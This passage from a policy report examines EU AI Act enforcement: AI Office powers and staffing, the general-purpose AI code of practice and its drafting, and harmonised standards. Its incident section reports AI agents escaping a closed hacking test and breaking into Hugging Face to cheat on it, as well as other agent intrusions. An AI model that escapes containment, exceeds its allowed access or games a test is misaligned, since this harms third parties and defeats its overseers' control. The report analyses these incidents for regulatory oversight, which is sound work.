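An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a developer an Article 91 request when the panel needs information for its own work. Experts outside the companies will often have suspicions they cannot confirm without such information.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three other channels that opened when enforcement began. Any person or company can use a complaint tool to report the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can report that model's developer through a separate channel. People who work with developers can use a secure whistleblower tool. The Office promises to keep submissions to all three confidential.

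None of these channels is well suited to an independent researcher who discovers that a model has attacked someone's website. The public complaint tool is for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and the other two channels are for people with a business or working relationship with a developer. Whistleblowers may be the most useful source of information, because few other people can see what happens during a company's internal tests.

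### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, whose platform hosts open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the intrusion came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

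Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. He complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before it went public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said the same of Anthropic, which had just disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests.

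The officials are probably right about what the Commission knew, since later reports also mention OpenAI's notification. Benifei's complaint makes more sense as a description of what Parliament knew, because developers report incidents to the AI Office, not to MEPs. Even so, the Office found out because OpenAI told it. The officials did not say when the notice came, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI accepted responsibility.

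OpenAI had a legal duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", although the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so. The Commission has published a form for such reports, and filing one does not count as admitting fault, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should make companies more willing to report, but they still have to decide which incidents are serious.

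OpenAI seems to have set a high threshold for reporting incidents. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. It also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

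The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to people or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report future incidents. A definition based on harm covers near misses poorly. If an agent attacks a hospital and fails because an employee notices, it may cause no harm, but a regulator would learn as much about the model from that attack as from a successful one.

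### What the Commission has done so far

Reports differ on when the Commission sent its first formal requests for information and who received them, partly because it sent two kinds. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September, but that was the date of a press briefing where the Commission confirmed the requests again.

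One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name them, and said that other developers had not received one because the Commission was already in close contact with them. She asked the recipients how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

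The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company that receives a simple request can be fined only if its answer is misleading, and the Commission must issue a formal decision before it can fine the company for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar process for these letters, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, before imposing any fine. The first letters may therefore have carried less risk of a fine than the wording of Article 101 suggests.

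The Commission's public statements became tougher in September. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He called the Act "fully enforced" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" overstated the Commission's actions, since it had publicly done little more than send letters.

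On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of an investigation into the agents' attacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the story, says the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. In Dublin, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August letters cover the same subjects, so she was probably referring to those letters.

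Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers questioned whether the Act applied to the attacks at all. The agents had escaped from internal tests, and one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. If the Act only covers models on the market, a company could run its most dangerous experiments on a model before release without the AI Office having any authority over them. A court may eventually have to settle this, unless the Commission avoids the question by concentrating on released models.

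In November the Commission went back to both companies with more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which parts of the EU they had affected, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups, two MEPs and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the whole range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, demand under Article 93 or fine.

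That is slow compared with the US government, which took Anthropic's models off the market in June with ninety minutes' notice, but less slow for a new regulator that has to build a case it can defend in court. The November questions suggest that the Office is still establishing basic facts, including how many incidents took place, months after the first ones became public.

### Thirty-six people

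The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. OpenAI and Anthropic alone released at least five models in September 2026. If the unit had divided its staff among those five, it would have had about seven people for each and nobody left for Google, Meta, Mistral or the Chinese developers.

Hiring more people is difficult because developers compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reports that the Commission is looking for outside help from the scientific panel and from specialised AI safety firms. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. Experts who carry out evaluations must be independent of any developer, but many people with experience testing frontier models gained it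 by working with one.

Legal powers make up for some of the shortage. The Commission can fine a company that lies to it, whereas a company that lies to AISI risks losing the institute's goodwill. The Office can also demand a developer's own test records and check them for contradictions, which takes fewer people than repeating the tests. Tax authorities similarly check a small share of returns and rely on penalties to keep other taxpayers reasonably honest.

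The Office can rely on developers' own reports only if it can sometimes catch false ones. For example, a developer might tell the Office that its monitor catches nearly every agent that tries to escape its sandbox. AISI's experiments show that the catch rate depends heavily on the model and the type of sandbox, and the Office couldn't tell from reading the report whether the developer had tested the right cases. The open letter also argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

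The Office has much stronger powers than AISI, but for now it probably knows less about the inside of a frontier model, because AISI has had far more practice. The Commission could buy some of that expertise from contractors, but it would still need staff who could judge the contractors' work.

Because the Office has so few people, its choice of priorities matters a great deal. Axel Voss, a German MEP, told Bertuzzi that he hoped the Office would not waste energy on "niche concerns" and would follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned against devoting all its resources to hacking and loss of control. She wanted the Office to also check whether developers had considered fundamental rights. The safety questions known so far lean towards hacking and loss of control, which is understandable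 after a summer of runaway agents. The copyright letters are the main exception.

### Who can question the Office

The AI Office cannot be held to account separately from the Commission because legally it is the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* quotes the Act's definition of the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office has no board or budget of its own, and its leaders lack the protected terms that heads of independent regulators often have. It also promotes AI in Europe, through research and support for companies, while policing the same industry.

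Developers have the best means of challenging the Commission. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The August regulation also covers written observations, access to the Commission's file, the protection of business secrets and limitation periods, which stop the Commission from punishing old breaches. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, had asked for "significant improvements" to the draft.

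A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which have unlimited jurisdiction over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. The courts can also review other decisions, such as a recall, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. When reviewing these other decisions, however, judges mainly check whether the Commission followed the law and avoided obvious errors, and do not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

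Court review protects companies well but takes a long time. Intel fought a €1.06 billion competition fine from 2009 until 2024, and won. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a case of that length ended. The prospect of years of litigation also gives the Office's small team a reason to choose easy cases or settle for commitments.

People who think the Commission has done too little have less recourse to the courts. A company can challenge a fine addressed to it, but a user who wants the Commission to investigate a model would normally struggle to show the direct personal stake that EU courts require. Any EU citizen or resident can, however, complain to the European Ombudsman about maladministration, such as an ignored complaint or an unjustified refusal to release documents. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files and publish criticism, but cannot force it to act differently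 and would not judge whether a model was safe.

The European Parliament can summon Virkkunen, question her in writing and press the Office through the EU budget. Its strongest power is a motion of censure, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast and removes all the commissioners together. MEPs are unlikely to use it over a weak evaluation of a chatbot. In practice, Parliament relies on embarrassment, and Benifei's complaint shows how this works and where it falls short. The complaint got attention, but he apparently did not know that OpenAI had already told the Commission.

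Member states monitor the Office through the AI Board, where each has a representative. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model and inform it of measures it takes, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation or the measures. The Board has also depended on the Office to provide its secretariat and prepare its agenda, which is awkward for a body meant to oversee the Office. In November the Board adopted rules for an elected chair with a two-year term, who may be able to follow a case for longer than a chair from the EU presidency, which rotates every six months. Governments have more control over procedure. The August regulation followed the opinion of a committee in which they vote, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

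The advisory forum includes companies, civil society and researchers. On 16 November it elected two co-chairs, Lázaro Cabrera for non-commercial members and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata, for commercial ones. Lázaro Cabrera can now raise her concern about headline-driven enforcement directly with the Office. At the same meeting, the forum heard about the Office's enforcement work. It can ask questions about that work, but its advice is not binding.

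The scientific panel has more influence because the Commission will have to explain itself if it does nothing about an alert from 31 experts and the danger materialises. But the panel's main job is to examine models, and it has no power to audit the Office. The Commission also selects the members of both the panel and the forum.

### Whether an independent agency would be better

The Commission negotiates trade with the US while the AI Office investigates American companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American business, as it had with the EU's rules for digital markets. A commissioner who wants lower tariffs on European cars has a reason to ask a colleague to delay a fine on OpenAI. People outside the Commission might not find out, because the delay could look like ordinary caution.

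The worry has some basis. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission was holding back a fine on Google's advertising business while it waited for the US to cut car tariffs. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. Trade considerations apparently delayed the fine but did not stop it. There is no public evidence that they have affected an AI Act case, but there is little to examine because there have been no evaluations or fines so far.

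An independent agency would keep such cases away from the trade negotiators. It could also leave promoting AI to the Commission, and MEPs could question its director about individual decisions. Its independence would matter most for a recall, which would hurt an American company immediately and might disrupt thousands of European businesses that use its model.

The case against creating a new AI agency is partly legal. EU courts have long limited how much discretion the EU's institutions can give agencies, and deciding whether a systemic risk justifies recalling a model takes a lot of discretion. The limits are not absolute, since the EU's securities regulator can fine credit rating agencies, but it applies more detailed rules. A new agency would also need new legislation, which could take years and give developers and governments a chance to weaken the AI Act. Moving to new offices would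 also take up some of the 36 evaluators' time during that period.

A technical agency might also have less political weight than the Commission in a confrontation with Washington, especially if it needed the Commission's help to respond to a tariff. Moving the decision to the agency would not eliminate trade pressure, since member states' governments and the Commission would still influence its budget and the choice of its director.

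European medicines regulation offers a compromise. The European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and publishes its opinion, and the Commission then makes the legal decision. If an independent body evaluated AI models in the same way, the Commission could still decide against a recall for the sake of trade, but the evaluators' findings would already be public. The current Act allows a weaker version. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate a model, and it could promise in advance to publish their conclusions, except for business secrets and details that would help an attacker.

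## The EU code of practice, written with the companies it covers

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Lawmakers wrote these duties quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and detailed rules would soon have gone out of date. France, Germany and Italy also opposed untested rules for these models and proposed self-regulation through codes. As a compromise, the Act sets general duties and a code of practice fills in the details.

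Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drafting of the code (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 56 Codes of Practice*). It set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself, so companies that wanted a say had a reason to take part.

Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission promises that this will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission has also said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

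Signing the code does not make a company immune, however. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Suppose a signatory runs all the tests it promised and its model still helps someone attack a power grid. The company could cite the code in its defence, but the AI Office could decide that the tests were too weak to satisfy the Act.

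### Ten months of drafting

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts worked unpaid, and the Office required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal risk management.

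Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers had their first separate workshop on 23 October. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments on each. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate on 1 August, the day before developers' duties took effect.

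The rule on outside testing changed considerably during drafting. The first draft called for such testing, and the chairs summarised the reactions in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). Developers argued that there were too few qualified testers and feared that the rule would amount to requiring approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory tests before every release.

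The second draft kept the testing but listed cases in which a developer could skip it. It also clarified that developers did not have to follow the testers' advice, and that developers' reports to the AI Office were due at release, not before. The final version kept testing mandatory, though some developers had wanted it to be voluntary, and reduced the exceptions to two. Developers did not have to wait for anyone's approval.

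Companies also gained more time to report. The second draft encouraged them to send their reports two weeks before release. The final version drops this and lets a company send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter version without delay and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. Another change favoured outside researchers. The second draft suggested that those who found a problem in a released model might have to wait 60 days to publish. The final version normally limits the delay to 30 business days, or about six weeks.

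### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory first writes a framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. It must review the framework at least once a year and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

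For each model, the company then sends the AI Office a model report. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report includes the test results, any available reports from outside testers, and at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. The samples let the Office's small staff check the company's summary against the model's behaviour. But if a model misbehaved in one run out of a hundred, five random samples would have only about a 5% chance of including one of those runs. The Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more, and companies must also send any runs that are important for understanding a risk.

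Outside testers must be independent of the developer and get adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most tests. That would help AISI, which sometimes gets too little time with a model. But the figure is only an example, and companies don't have to choose AISI as their tester.

A company can skip outside testing if the new model is as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process or was on the market before the code. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, so this exception should rarely cover a model that advances the frontier. A company can also skip outside testing if it looks early for qualified testers, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.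 A company could abuse this second exception by offering testers poor terms, but it has to justify its use of the exception to the AI Office.

The chapter also turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

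The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI has signed the code, so it should have reported a break-in like the one at Hugging Face within five days. The date of its notice is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline. The chapter does not require a separate report on a near miss, but a company may have to update its model report after one.

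### Where developers set their own limits

Signatories promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each company decides what "acceptable" means. For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. It then describes the safeguards each tier requires and explains why they are enough, with a margin for error.

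Two companies could follow these rules and set very different thresholds for their strictest safeguards. One might require them once a model can help a biology graduate make a known virus, and another only once a model can help an expert design a new one. It is as if each carmaker could choose how much injury risk its cars could pose and still earn five stars, as long as it explained the choice to NHTSA.

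A high tier does not necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "critical" and released it with filters. Under the code, a company can release such a model if it concludes that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

The second draft would have given companies less freedom. Companies would have had to, where possible, define their tiers on a scale comparable across companies and follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final rule on tiers leaves out both requirements, though companies must still read the chapter together with the Office's guidance on the Act. The public record does not show who asked for this change.

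There was a reasonable case against fixed thresholds in 2025, because researchers had no agreed way to measure many of these risks and a threshold might soon have been too strict or too lax. The chapter requires "state of the art" methods in many places, which it defines as going beyond what companies usually do. But it defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept among themselves, and a measure can count as "appropriate" because it follows best practice. Companies can therefore help set the standard that the Office uses to judge them.

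The Office can still tell a company that its threshold is too high. But because the code sets no common limit, the Office would have to show that the company's choice breaches the Act's general duties, which is harder to prove than a missed deadline or a missing report.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories and one partial one.

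| Position | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, AI Studio Delta | By following the code |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | By following the code on safety, and by other adequate means on transparency and copyright |
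| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others | By other adequate means |

Most leading Western developers have signed the code, but its safety chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk, so it has no practical effect yet for many of the smaller signatories.

Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties and must convince the AI Office that their own methods meet them. The Commission has warned that these companies may receive more requests for information. Nemitz and Oueslati argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that proving compliance this way takes far more work than following the code. Meta was apparently willing to do the extra work, since it announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign.

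### Did the companies have too much influence?

The best-documented complaint is about access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, reports that developers met the chairs in dedicated workshops that about 350 other organisations could not attend. Most of those organisations took part in large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, organisers said only minor changes were possible.

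The campaigners also objected to the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process and summarise comments. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

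In the final weeks, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, a policy researcher, wrote in June that leading US companies had received exclusive access to the latest text. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of the European Parliament also complained in July that Parliament had no say on the last changes, although most developers had reportedly seen the full text.

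It is harder to prove that access changed the code. The strongest evidence concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks every company had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked for this assessment to become optional, using identical wording in papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft made it optional, and the final version does not include discrimination among its four named risks.

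The chairs could have reached the same conclusion without lobbying. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The Center for Democracy and Technology rejected this reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) because the Act's introduction gives discrimination as an example of systemic risk. Both readings are plausible, so the companies' request probably helped but may not have been decisive.

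Defenders of the process reply that the Act invites developers to take part in the drafting and gives everyone else only a supporting role. Developers are also the only companies that have to follow the code, and they know best how their models work. The experts wrote the text and did not need the companies' agreement. Andrews reports that CCIA, the technology companies' association, still found the final version too prescriptive. An essay in Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft went beyond the Act and that the Commission could not lawfully approve it unchanged.

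This defence justifies the workshops well, but it is weaker for the companies' exclusive access to the late text. Companies can explain what is technically possible without being the only outsiders to see the last changes. Their knowledge also gives them no special authority on how much risk the public should accept.

The companies probably had the most influence through their ability to refuse to sign. A voluntary code without OpenAI or Google would have embarrassed the Commission, which was also under pressure from Washington. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was giving in too easily, because it could have imposed rules without any signatures. But that would have taken longer, and the duties were due to start in August.

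It is hard to hold anyone responsible for the final code. The chairs wrote the text, the companies chose whether to sign it, and the Commission and the member states approved it, but no elected body voted on it. The chairs also signed confidentiality declarations that forbid them to discuss details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written permission. An MEP can ask the Commission why a safeguard was removed, but the person who removed it may not be free to answer.

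### Who can change the code

The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, and the Commission expects one at least every two years, which would mean by about July 2027. The Act does not specify who should write the next version. The Office could appoint independent experts again or give companies a larger part in the drafting. The Office and the AI Board must also monitor whether the code is achieving its aims.

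Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Its discussions could affect what the vaguer commitments mean in practice long before anyone rewrites them. Civil society groups can raise concerns in the Act's advisory forum.

The Commission could also give the code "general validity" throughout the EU, with the approval of a committee of member states. Lawyers are not sure exactly what this would do, but it might make the code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for Meta and other companies that never signed. European technical standards may eventually replace the code, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models when the code came out.

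## European technical standards and the bodies that check compliance

The code of practice covers general-purpose models. Most of the AI Act deals with "high-risk" AI systems, which are finished products for uses where mistakes can seriously harm people, such as ranking job applicants, helping to run a power grid or identifying faces for the police. The Act sets out what the developers of these systems must achieve and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, which private organisations write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, and in most cases it checks its own compliance.

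### From "acceptable" risk to a test

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to find the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies from 34 countries, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards in five working groups.

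The committee sent out its draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) for comment in May 2026. The draft turns Article 9 into a series of steps. A company that makes hiring software would first write down how much risk it will accept. It would then list what could go wrong when employers use the tool as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It would test the tool according to a written plan, reduce the risks that exceed its limits, and judge the remaining risks individually and together. After launch, it would have to collect information about how the tool performs and act on it.

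The draft requires "objective criteria" for acceptable risk but leaves the developer to set the level. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified men and 3% of qualified women. The tool passes if the developer's criterion allows a gap of one percentage point. It fails if the developer instead chooses an equally objective criterion that limits one group's error rate to 1.25 times the other's, because 3% is 1.5 times 2%. JTC 21 is also drafting a standard on bias, which may narrow the developer's choice.

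National standards bodies collect comments on a draft during a public enquiry open to anyone, and normally hold a formal vote on the final text. The European Commission then assesses it. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it would use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence. The Commission will have to decide whether a standard that lets each developer choose its own limit leaves room for arbitrary choices.

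If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 gives developers who follow the standard the presumption of compliance only after that citation. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence but does not remove the duty to comply. If the developer of a hiring tool followed the standard, an authority that doubts the tool has to show why it breaks the law. A developer that uses its own methods has to show that they are good enough. Following a standard is voluntary, but most companies will probably do so because it is easier to defend.

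### One finished standard and a postponed deadline

By July 2026 CEN and CENELEC had finished one of the main standards the Commission had requested. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced this standard on quality management, which covers the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and changes its systems. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 18 published documents from JTC 21. But it lists the standards on risk management, bias, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment as under development.

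A published standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only after the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission begins its review only after publication. CEN and CENELEC describe EN 18286 as harmonised, and the database Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force since 14 October, but neither description means that the Commission has cited it. As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act.

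The work is slow partly because it is difficult. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* set out what the Commission's scientists expected from the standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the scientists wanted standards to be both generic and sensitive to context, and that this is hardly feasible. An error rate that is tolerable in a hiring tool could be disastrous in a power grid. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

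In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary" and says the drafters would address any comments in the standard's next version. If a trade union found a serious gap, developers could therefore rely on the uncorrected text for some time. The shortcut apparently did not apply to EN 18286, because iTeh's online standards catalogue shows a formal vote on it closing in June 2026.

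The AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices a year later. Without standards, developers would have had to work out for themselves what the Act required. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus, and Parliament adopted the AI amendment in June 2026. 第一财经 reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

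The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not change. The delay may not fully solve the Commission's problem either. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft standard on logging, was forecast for publication on 30 May 2027. If JTC 21 meets that date, the Commission will have six months to assess the standard, and developers will have to adapt their products in whatever time is left.

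Companies on the drafting committees also had an incentive to work slowly, because they benefit when the rules start later and slow drafting helped to delay them. Some people involved in the work suspected large technology companies of stalling on purpose because those companies preferred international standards. Nobody has proved this, and the technical difficulties could explain much of the delay.

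### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to compile one for *Bias baked in* (2025) by searching LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee. It added others named in colleagues' posts, and a few it found through conference pages and similar sources.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
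|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the members. More than half of the corporate members came from European companies, most of which had a single representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

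Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every person's membership. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts took part, so the sample covers at most about 70% of them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,000, but this includes contributors in national bodies. The group saw no reason to suspect a bias in who lists their membership online, but consultants may be more likely to do so than civil servants because they can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee.

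In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of the committee and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire from March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot check the questionnaire results because they are on a platform that only participants and some officials can access.

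These figures may conflict less than they seem to. If consultants count as non-corporate, 62% of the members in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample did not work for a corporation. The questionnaire could have produced a similar figure if it counted consultants as independents. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends largely on whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to disclose publicly.

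Member counts also understate a large company's influence, because a company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Joining several national bodies matters most in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach consensus. National delegations take the strategic decisions, and the head of each delegation must follow the position agreed in their country. But industry also makes up more than half of the French, British and Dutch national committees. In February 2024 Microsoft hosted a meeting of JTC 21 in its Dublin office together with the Irish standards body, whose delegation was led by a Microsoft employee.

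EU law gives four groups, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, the right to take part in standard-setting. They have no vote, but they have some influence. The small-business group chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's work on inclusiveness. The EU pays the trade unions about €366,000 a year for all their standards work, including AI, while a company the size of Microsoft could easily spend more on AI standards alone.

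CEN and CENELEC did not answer the study directly, and the committee's secretariat did not reply to the campaigners' request for a list of participants. The two organisations defended their openness in a statement that the Commission attached to its reply to the Ombudsman. They cited the public enquiry, the committee's website and LinkedIn group, and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said these efforts were greater than is customary for other standards. They also quoted the rule that working documents should stay within the bodies doing the work. Anyone can therefore comment on a finished draft, but most people cannot find out who proposed a particular sentence.

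### Three court cases

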